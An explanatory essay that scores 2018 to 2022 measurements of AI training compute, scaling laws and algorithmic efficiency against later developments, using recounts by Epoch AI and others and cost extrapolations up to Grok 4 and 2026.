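# How well AI progress measurements from 2018 to 2022 predicted later developments

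## What was measured between 2018 and 2022, and what counts as a correct prediction?

AI progress has no agreed unit. Between 2018 and 2022, a fairly small group of researchers, many of them at OpenAI, published numbers that could serve as substitutes: how quickly the computation used for the largest AI systems was growing, how quickly better methods reduced the computation needed for a given result, and how much a system's errors fell as its developers made it larger. Forecasters and policy analysts extrapolated from these numbers. Enough time has passed to compare both the numbers and the projections with what happened.

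All of this work concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, the network processes examples, and an automatic procedure shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network is called a *model*. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the field calls *compute*.

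In May 2018, *AI and compute*, an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute used to train well-known systems and reported that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained language models of many sizes and fitted formulas, called *scaling laws*, that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the compute used. Four months later, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated how much less compute newer designs needed to reach the same performance. On a standard image-recognition test, the compute needed had halved every 16 months. All three projects used compute as a unit, and they shared some of the same people.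 Hernandez worked on the first and third, Tom Brown worked on both 2020 papers, and Amodei guided the scaling-law project.

Researchers revised each measurement in 2022. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) measured training compute again, using 123 systems instead of the 15 in the 2018 analysis. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the *compute-optimal* balance between model size and amount of training text, meaning the balance that gives the lowest error for a given compute budget. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated efficiency gains again, this time by fitting a statistical model to published results.

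### The units

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS or FLOP/s usually means operations per second, which is a speed, but the literature uses these terms inconsistently. A *petaflop/s-day* is the number of operations a machine performs in one day at 10^15 operations per second, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time to give a quantity. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many operations.

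*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train one model. Amodei and Hernandez preferred it to chip speed or data centre capacity because they thought it was "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". They also said it was more practical, because compute is easy to count and new ideas and data are hard to track.

A *token* is a word or part of one; the text that Kaplan and colleagues used averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average penalty for how little probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a lower loss is better. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 1.39 for a probability of one in four, zero for a probability of one, and 10.8 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues'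 vocabulary.

Parameters, tokens and training compute are tied together by a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. The rule therefore gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, close to the 3,640 that Lohn and Musser quote.

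*Inference* means running the finished model to produce answers. It needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, but that computation is repeated with every use. All three of the original measurements left inference out of their headline figures, although OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it already accounted for most neural-network compute. Hernandez and Brown said they cared more about which systems it was possible to produce than about the cost of running them.

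The study measured *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Growth in *effective compute* is growth in compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's summary of the study compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

### AlexNet, counted twice

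The 2018 trend line starts near AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's developers did not publish a FLOP count, so OpenAI estimated one in two independent ways.

One way is to count the operations that the network's design implies. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. Taking one image from pixels to a guess at its label requires about 0.75 billion add-multiply pairs. Each pair counts as two operations, and the backward pass brings in the same factor of three as before:

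1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The inputs as printed actually multiply to 4.9 × 10^17, or 0.0056. OpenAI presumably rounded them for display.)

The other way ignores the design and looks at the machine. AlexNet's makers wrote that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Such a card can perform at most about 0.00158 petaflop/s. No real program keeps a chip fully busy, so OpenAI assumed that a third of the peak speed went into useful work:

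2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounded to 5 × 10^17 FLOP along the way and so printed 0.0058.

The two published estimates differ by about 7%, which is closer agreement than the method can reliably produce. The second estimate assumes that the cards ran at one-third of their peak, an educated guess from experience. If they had run at half their peak, it would have been about 0.0087 petaflop/s-days. For a much larger project, an automated search for network designs, the same two methods gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

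OpenAI's post reported that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017, which is a little over 18 doublings. An error of a factor of three at one end amounts to 1.6 doublings and would change the doubling time by roughly a tenth, which is tolerable for a trend of this size. A poor choice of systems could still distort the trend, even if every estimate were accurate. OpenAI plotted relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to permit an estimate, and those systems may not represent the frontier.

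### From doubling times to yearly growth

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means growth of about 11.5 times a year (2^3.53), and a doubling time of 16 months means about 1.7 times a year (2^0.75). Erdil and Besiroglu make the same conversion for 16 months and get 68% annual growth. The formula also applies to the halving time of compute requirements, because efficiency doubles each time the compute requirement halves.

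| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× | Training compute, later wording of the 2018 post |
| 3.5 months | 10.8× | about 145,000× | Training compute, original wording |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× | Algorithmic efficiency in image recognition |
| 18 months | 1.6× | 10× | Moore's law, original wording of the 2018 post |
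| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× | Moore's law, later wording |

Moore's law, the regular growth in what a computer chip can do, is the standard yardstick in this literature. The table has two rows for it and two for training compute because OpenAI changed its text. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the earlier version, with a doubling time of 3.5 months in the prose and 3.43 under the chart. The five-year column shows how much rounding the doubling time changes the total growth. OpenAI also described its trend as roughly a factor of ten each year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months and gives growth of 100,000 times in five years, about half of what 3.4 months gives.

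### What the researchers claimed

A doubling time describes past growth and becomes a forecast only when someone extends the trend, which OpenAI did very cautiously. The post's strongest statement about the future was that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". A reader could accept that and still think the trend would probably stop. OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit how many chips developers could run together, and physics to limit the chips themselves. It said growth might continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, but that past trends could not show how long this one would last. Colleagues who extended the data back to 1959 in a 2019 addendum said they were very uncertain about the future of compute.

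These hedges deserve full credit, but they are compatible with almost any outcome, so they cannot usefully be scored as right or wrong. The post opened with the 3.4-month doubling time, the 300,000-fold increase, and advice to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day for as long as the trend continued. Readers remember figures like these better than qualifications, so the doubling time is the claim worth scoring.

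Hernandez and Brown went further and declined to extrapolate at all, because they thought credible forecasting was a substantial job in itself and would rather skip it than do it badly. More usefully, they said in advance that if efficiency came to improve only about twofold every five years, that would be a widely understandable sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

Kaplan and colleagues meant their scaling laws to yield predictions, and they wrote that they expected larger language models to perform better than the models of the time. They added that the improvement must flatten out before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data, where the largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

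### Why they wrote for policymakers

OpenAI included remarks to governments with each of its measurements of compute and efficiency. Hernandez and Brown explained that experts disagreed massively about how much progress to expect, and that people who had to allocate money and attention needed evidence to debate. In the 2018 post, OpenAI linked the numbers to safety and malicious use, which it wanted governments to address before the capabilities arrived. By 2019, it was also arguing that if some kinds of AI research were becoming more expensive, policymakers should consider increasing funding for academic work, a case it had already made in testimony to Congress.

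Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later at the AI company Anthropic, turned this into a general programme. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, summarised more than 40 presentations from a Stanford workshop on how to measure AI's progress and impact. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI, and used Moore's law as the precedent. Moore's law had let officials plan around how much computation they could buy at a given price by a given year, and scaling laws might similarly give them a rough idea of systems that nobody had built yet.

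Companies that supply statistics on their own industry may have a commercial interest in what those statistics show. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not measure AI, private firms would fund measurement schemes that suited narrow commercial interests. Hernandez and Brown noted that a benchmark they cited for optimisation software came from the chief executive of a firm that sold such software, who therefore had an incentive to show large gains. The same caution applies to an AI laboratory reporting on the speed of AI, and is a reason to check its numbers against outside recounts. Such checks are possible for OpenAI's numbers because it published its methods and worked examples.

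### How to score a measurement

An accurate measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion if someone extrapolates it too far or treats it as a measure of something else. Suppose someone accurately weighs a puppy every week for two months and works out a doubling time. The doubling stops when the puppy grows up, so ordering five years of dog food from the curve would be the first kind of mistake. Taking the dog's weight as a sign of how well it obeys would be the second.

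Whether a measurement "predicted" later developments is likewise several questions, and they can have different answers for the same number:

1. Did the researchers measure the past correctly?
2. Did the trend continue after they published?
3. Did users apply the number to something it did not measure?

To measure past progress correctly, researchers have to count operations accurately and choose sensibly which systems to include. To measure efficiency, they also have to choose a sensible level of performance to hold fixed. Later researchers with more data can check all of this, and if they get a different figure for the same years, the original measurement was wrong.

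Testing whether a trend continued means tracking the same quantity, defined the same way, in the years after publication. A later break in the trend does not make the earlier figure false. For compute and efficiency, the test is whether the trend continued over time. Scaling laws do not include dates, so the test is whether the formula still holds for models far larger than those used to fit it.

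Misapplication is the hardest of these to judge, because nearly every interesting use of the numbers needs an added assumption. Training compute is a count of operations. Lohn and Musser had to add a price for computation when they projected the cost of future models. Predicting capability from compute requires a much larger assumption about how the extra operations improve a model. Efficiency in recognising photographs need not equal efficiency in writing software, and a lower loss on web text does not directly measure usefulness. If a forecast failed because one of these added assumptions was wrong, the error was in the forecast, not the measurement. The researchers who made the measurement share responsibility only if their paper encouraged the assumption.

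## Did training compute keep doubling every 3.4 months?

Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had done so from AlphaGo Zero onward, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have taken about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that maintains a large public database of AI models, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 45,000 times less. Compute still grew roughly 3,500-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, which is nearly twelve doublings in under eight years, compared with twenty-seven under the 2018 trend.

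OpenAI's choice of systems made growth before 2018 look somewhat faster than it was, and growth also slowed after 2018. The measurement error and the real slowdown are hard to separate because the same few Go-playing programs influence the estimates of both.

### The fifteen systems

Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which appeared just over 60 months later. The doubling time calculated from those two systems, without the other thirteen systems, is 3.3 months.

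With so few points, the trend depends heavily on which results are included. OpenAI left out six important results that had used little compute, listing them in an appendix instead. One was the Transformer, the 2017 network design that later language models adopted, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Leaving out such results is reasonable if the aim is to track the largest training runs, but it means that a handful of very large projects determine the slope.

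OpenAI's estimates of training compute for individual systems have mostly held up. OpenAI published its calculations for eleven systems, ten of which are in Epoch AI's current table of models. For nine of the ten, the two estimates agree to within a factor of about 1.5. The exception is a 2014 translation model, for which Epoch's estimate is about seven times higher than OpenAI's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch's database grew out of work by Sevilla and colleagues, who borrowed OpenAI's counting methods.

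The 3.4-month doubling time depends on the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is uncertain. OpenAI's figure of a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch now lists 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less. Epoch's figure may leave out the simulated games that generated training data, which used most of the compute behind the AlphaGo systems, but this is a guess. If Epoch's figure is right, compute rose only about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months.

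The trend may not have come entirely from the miscount of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Google's neural translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, by both OpenAI's and Epoch's estimates, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. But this estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI started from a nine-day run on 96 graphics cards and multiplied its compute by about 32, because the production version used between 100 and 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times. That reasoning supports any multiplier from 10 to 100, and OpenAI took the geometric mean. Without the multiplier, the doubling time would be 5.4 months. Some of the systems that most influenced the slope of the trend were therefore also among those whose compute was hardest to estimate.

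### Later counts

In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI published its post. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is less than one doubling, while the trend predicted nine. Epoch's current table lists no language model trained with more compute than GPT-3 until August 2021, so by this measure the compute used in the largest training runs had barely grown in more than three years.

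Lyzhov was right that the trend had broken, but starting the comparison from an extreme record exaggerates the stall, and ending on one would exaggerate growth. The problem with AlphaGo Zero's compute count also affects the result. Using Epoch's current figure, GPT-3 took nearly 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and the stall disappears.

To avoid relying on individual record holders, Sevilla and colleagues fitted lines through many more systems and concluded that there were two simultaneous trends. For 72 "regular-scale" models published between 2010 and 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months. For 16 "large-scale" models from September 2015 onward, it doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. The large-scale trend began with two to three orders of magnitude more compute than the regular-scale one. The researchers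 calculated the intervals by refitting the lines to 1,000 random resamplings of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors in those estimates.

The division between the two groups is questionable. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. A model counted as large-scale if its compute (on a logarithmic scale) was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. They said that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth of the large models might be noise.

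They also refitted the trend over OpenAI's own period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, with 31 models instead of 15, which is more useful for judging OpenAI's figure. The doubling time was 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI's 3.4 months is well within that interval, so the original measurement looks fairly good.

However, the two fitted lines in this refit do not meet. The line for the years up to December 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the following years starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The large game-playing systems, bunched near the end of the earlier period, plausibly tilted its line upward, since the field did not suddenly cut its training compute by 95%. The same systems can still skew the trend in a sample twice as large.

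Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 using 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010. Compute for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at their release, grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7), but a single rate described the period poorly. For these models, an exponential with a change of slope and one with a sudden jump each outperformed a steady exponential in all 1,000 resamplings, with or without the two largest AlphaGo programs. The best-fitting date for a change of slope was January 2018, a few months before OpenAI published its analysis, but the 80% interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

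After the change, training compute grew 4.2 times a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9), doubling every 5.8 months. This estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch considered unrepresentative because they were game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulation. Including both lowers growth after the change to 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1), or one doubling every seven months. Growth slowed with or without the two systems, and excluding them makes the slowdown look smaller.

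In 2018, OpenAI presented AlphaGo Zero as the most visible example of a new way to spread training over many chips, and thought other applications of that size might already be running in commercial products. But by OpenAI's count, AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, and language models took more than two years to match its training compute.

The definition of a large-scale model affects the growth estimate as much as the choice of models does. Epoch's earlier definition, applied to the same data for 2010 to 2024, gives growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. The intervals around those two figures do not overlap. They measure only the uncertainty within each definition, not the uncertainty about which definition to use.

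### How much was sampling, and how much was a slowdown?

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months equals 3.5 doublings a year. In Epoch's larger dataset, training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 6.9 a year before June 2020, or 2.8 doublings, and by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018, or 2.1 doublings. On these figures, about half of the drop from 3.5 to 2.1 doublings a year comes from OpenAI's sample and half from slower growth.

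That split probably overstates OpenAI's sampling error, because Epoch's earlier period runs from 2010 to June 2020 and so includes more than two years of the slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues' refit covers the right years and gives 3.2 doublings a year, which would make sampling error only about a fifth of the total error. But the refit includes the AlphaGo programs, so it probably understates sampling error. The true share is likely between a fifth and a half, which would make the slowdown the larger part of the error.

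The slowdown was easy to miss for anyone watching language models at the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018 and that GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 two years later. That is a 17,000-fold increase, or a doubling every 1.7 months, about twice as fast as the 3.4-month rate. Language models had started far below the largest systems and were catching up. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest, growth slowed to about five times a year around the middle of 2020, close to the launch of GPT-3.

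### CSET's claim about GPT-3

Writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2022, Lohn and Musser said that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3".

A figure in the same report's executive summary refutes this. It puts the compute of the 2020 model at 600,000 times that of AlexNet, which is 19.2 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 140 million-fold. OpenAI had already counted a 300,000-fold rise by October 2017, so the rise from there to 600,000-fold was a single doubling in 31 months.

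Lohn and Musser noticed part of the shortfall. Their trendline predicted that the largest model on the day of GPT-3's release would use 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used about 3,640. Later in the report, they wrote that GPT-3 had fallen below the curve and that the trend might already be slowing. This conflicts with the mistaken sentence, but the report's main argument, that this rate of growth could not last, does not depend on that sentence.

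A shortfall of 5.5 times looks fairly small beside an error of more than 200-fold because the line sits well below the frontier. Extended backward at the same rate, it passes about 40 times below AlexNet and nearly 50 times below AlphaGo Zero (by OpenAI's count). That can easily happen when a line goes through the middle of a scatter of points instead of along the top. A lead of nearly 50 times equals 5.6 doublings, so the frontier could have stayed flat for 19 months after AlphaGo Zero and still been above the line. GPT-3 arrived after 31 months, and its shortfall looks small on a logarithmic chart.

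By the end of 2021, the gap had grown to a factor of more than 40. The trendline had reached just over one million petaflop/s-days, while the largest entry for that year in Epoch's current table, Google's FLAN, used 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 23,000 petaflop/s-days.

### Extrapolating to Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, which makes it a convenient end point. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the 2018 trend has 92.7 months to run:

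92.7 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27.3 doublings, or growth of about 1.6 × 10^8

1.4 × 10^23 FLOP × 1.6 × 10^8 ≈ 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP

The table repeats this calculation with other starting points and rates. For GPT-3 it uses Epoch's estimate of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Starting point | Assumed growth | Result for July 2025 | Compared with 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP | About 45,000 times too high |
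| CSET's trendline, May 2020 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP | About 940 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5 times a year | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.3 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Doubling every 5.7 months | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 times too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 times a year | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 times too low |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Doubling every 9.9 months | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 22 times too low |

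The top two rows use the same doubling time but differ by a factor of nearly 50, which is how far AlphaGo Zero sits above CSET's line. The error in the 3.4-month trend therefore depends on the starting point, though neither starting point gives a usable forecast. Starting from the largest model of 2017, the natural choice for predicting the largest model in the world, gives an error of a factor of 45,000. Starting from a line through the middle of the data reduces the error to a factor of about 940.

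The 9.9-month rate instead predicts too little compute, and changing the starting point does not fix this. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the result is about five times too low. Starting from the end of Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line, at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022, it is about 36 times too low. Even the fastest doubling time in their interval, 7.7 months, gives a result six times too low when starting from GPT-3. Google's PaLM was an early sign of this in April 2022, two months after their data ended. It used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the level at which the line had ended.

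In the same paper, Sevilla and colleagues also measured a 5.7-month doubling time for ordinary models, and extrapolating from it gives a result within 10% of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. But a reader in 2022 who wanted to know about the largest models would have used the paper's slower trend for those models. The paper correctly warned that this slower trend might be noise, and that warning deserved more attention than the number.

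Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 also gives a range that includes the estimate for Grok 4, but this makes the rate look slightly more predictive than it was. Epoch AI arrived at the rate in 2024 using data up to May of that year, which already covered most of the period from GPT-3 to Grok 4. A stricter test starts from the largest model Epoch then knew of, Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from there gives between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, which also includes the estimate for Grok 4.

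Epoch also asked what a forecaster could have predicted from the data available before GPT-3. Training compute had been growing 6.9 times a year for frontier models and 3.2 times a year for notable models as a whole. Extrapolated from GPT-3 to July 2025, those rates give 6 × 10^27 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The actual figure falls within this range, but the range spans a factor of 50, and the data available in 2020 could hardly have justified a narrower one.

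The close fit at Grok 4 also depends partly on the date. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model with an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3 would have reached that level between the end of 2023 and July 2024. The frontier was therefore at least six months behind that trend at the start of 2025, and Grok 4 returned it to the trend.

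### How solid is the Grok 4 figure?

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. It based this estimate on known details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up for Grok 4. xAI's public statements are often vague, and Epoch warns that the estimate carries significant uncertainty.

A moderate error in the estimate of Grok 4's compute would hardly affect the comparison above. If Grok 4 used three times more compute than estimated, CSET's line would still be about 300 times too high. If it used three times less, projecting from GPT-3 at the 9.9-month rate would still give a figure about seven times too low. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether compute grew four or five times a year.

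A company could have trained a larger model than Grok 4 in secret, but it is not plausible that the model was large enough to match the 2018 trend. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Matching the trend would have required a run 940 times larger, which would cost roughly $460 billion at the same price per operation.

The figures for other recent models are no more certain. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and the high end of the estimate is nine times the low end. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative. In 2018, OpenAI could confirm most of its counts with the researchers who had built the systems. The public data now cover far more models, but the counts for the largest ones have become less reliable.

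### The rate in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year. From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute grew about a billion-fold in just under 13 years, doubling every 5.1 months on average.

It is unclear how far this rate continued into 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Epoch has not published an estimate above Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP for any 2026 model, including the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed sharply or outsiders can no longer see it, and the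 public figures are consistent with both. Newer models also do not always use more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears to have had a smaller training run than its predecessor.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. At a growth rate of four to five times a year from Grok 4, training compute would have reached that threshold around the end of 2025. According to the question's background, developers often don't disclose the exact training compute of frontier models, so the first such run may already have happened without a public estimate.

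## Why did compute growth slow, and who foresaw it?

Training compute grew much faster than chips improved, so training became more expensive. Within two months of OpenAI's 2018 post, critics were estimating when it would become too expensive for anyone. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling time could not last, but growth slowed long before the money ran out. The slowdown came around 2018, when the most expensive project had cost perhaps $10 million, and compute then continued to grow four to five times a year.

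### Where the growth came from

The compute used in a training run is a product of three factors:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × length of the run

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor in training compute for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of the training run 1.53 times and the speed of the chips 1.41 times. For models with all three figures on record, the product of the three grew 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for compute. More chips account for about 40% of the growth (on a logarithmic scale), longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Changes in the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work added little, since that share rose only about 1.1 times a year in the 22 models with data.

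A faster chip usually costs more, so chip speed does not show how far a budget stretches. For that, the first two factors have to be rewritten in dollars:

training compute = cost of the hardware × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, collected 142 hardware and cloud prices and matched them to AI models. They found that the cost of buying the hardware for a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. They assumed that hardware performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.38 a year and that training time grew by a factor of 1.2. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with increased spending accounting for nearly two-thirds of that growth. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

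Developers keep their chips after a training run ends, so Cottier and colleagues prefer to count only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. On this *amortized* basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Amortized costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

Doubling compute every 3.4 months required 11.5 times more compute each year. If a dollar buys only 1.38 times more compute each year, the amortized cost of a training run has to grow more than eightfold annually. Longer runs don't avoid this, because they use up more of the hardware's value. They also can't sustain the growth for long. A developer can extend a one-week run to six months, but a second increase by the same factor would require a run of more than twelve years.

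### Two early objections

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run but only every twelve years more recently, while compute was rising tenfold in just under a year. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula subtracts a yearly rate from a number of years. Done correctly, the range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his dates forward by six months at most.)

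Carey set the spending ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He set the US government's at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would reach their ceiling in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Specialised chips would add another three or four years if they made computation a thousand times cheaper, giving an outer limit of ten years.

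Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years using proven hardware. Carey called this bold because, by his figures, private companies would have stopped keeping up with the trend by then. The forecast was badly wrong. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. That is more than a hundred times AlphaGo Zero's compute as OpenAI counted it, but continuing the trend would have required an increase of several hundred thousand times.

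Carey correctly predicted that the trend would end. Its early end is consistent with his forecast because he described his dates as upper bounds. But his spending ceilings did not cause the trend to end. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortized hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development was about $4 million, and Carey thought a company might pay 5,000 times as much.

The second objection was about what the extra compute had achieved. OpenAI had presented the growth in compute as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel drew the opposite lesson from the same data in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019. He argued that if the progress people had seen since 2012 had taken far more compute than they thought, each doubling of compute had produced less progress than they thought. Growth this fast was also less sustainable. He concluded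 that progress should slow fairly soon, and that the systems available when it did should be underwhelming.

Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because people usually take fast-growing inputs as a bad sign in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has soared while the discovery of new drugs has not sped up. He allowed that if some threshold amount of compute, such as an estimate of what the human brain uses, were nearly enough for human-like abilities, reaching it sooner would matter even if returns had been poor until then. But he doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

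*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, conceded that Garfinkel's reading was probably the right default. But it argued that people could judge AI's capability only imprecisely, so finding that AI systems used more compute than expected might also mean, to some extent, that they were already more capable than they looked. A commenter added that the industry would build more chip factories if someone was willing to pay for enormous numbers of processors.

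Garfinkel was right about compute growth but, so far, wrong about the disappointment. His inference holds only if returns on compute are similar across uses. The record up to 2017 came largely from image classifiers and game-playing programs, but in the 2020s developers spent most of their compute on language models, which turned out to have many more paying users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that its customers were not disappointed.

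### A model that costs more than the US economy

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser repeated Carey's exercise using the price of renting compute. At the advertised top speed of Google's TPU v3, a specialised AI processor, one petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450. They deliberately chose a low price, since real training programs reach at best 30 to 50% of a chip's top speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train, though they thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth.

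By the end of 2021, the trendline called for a model of just over one million petaflop/s-days:

1,000,000 petaflop/s-days × $450 ≈ $450 million

They then let the cost double every 3.4 months and compared it with the largest science projects they could find.

| Date on the trendline | Cost of one training run | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
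| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as the same share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | about $27 trillion | The entire US economy |

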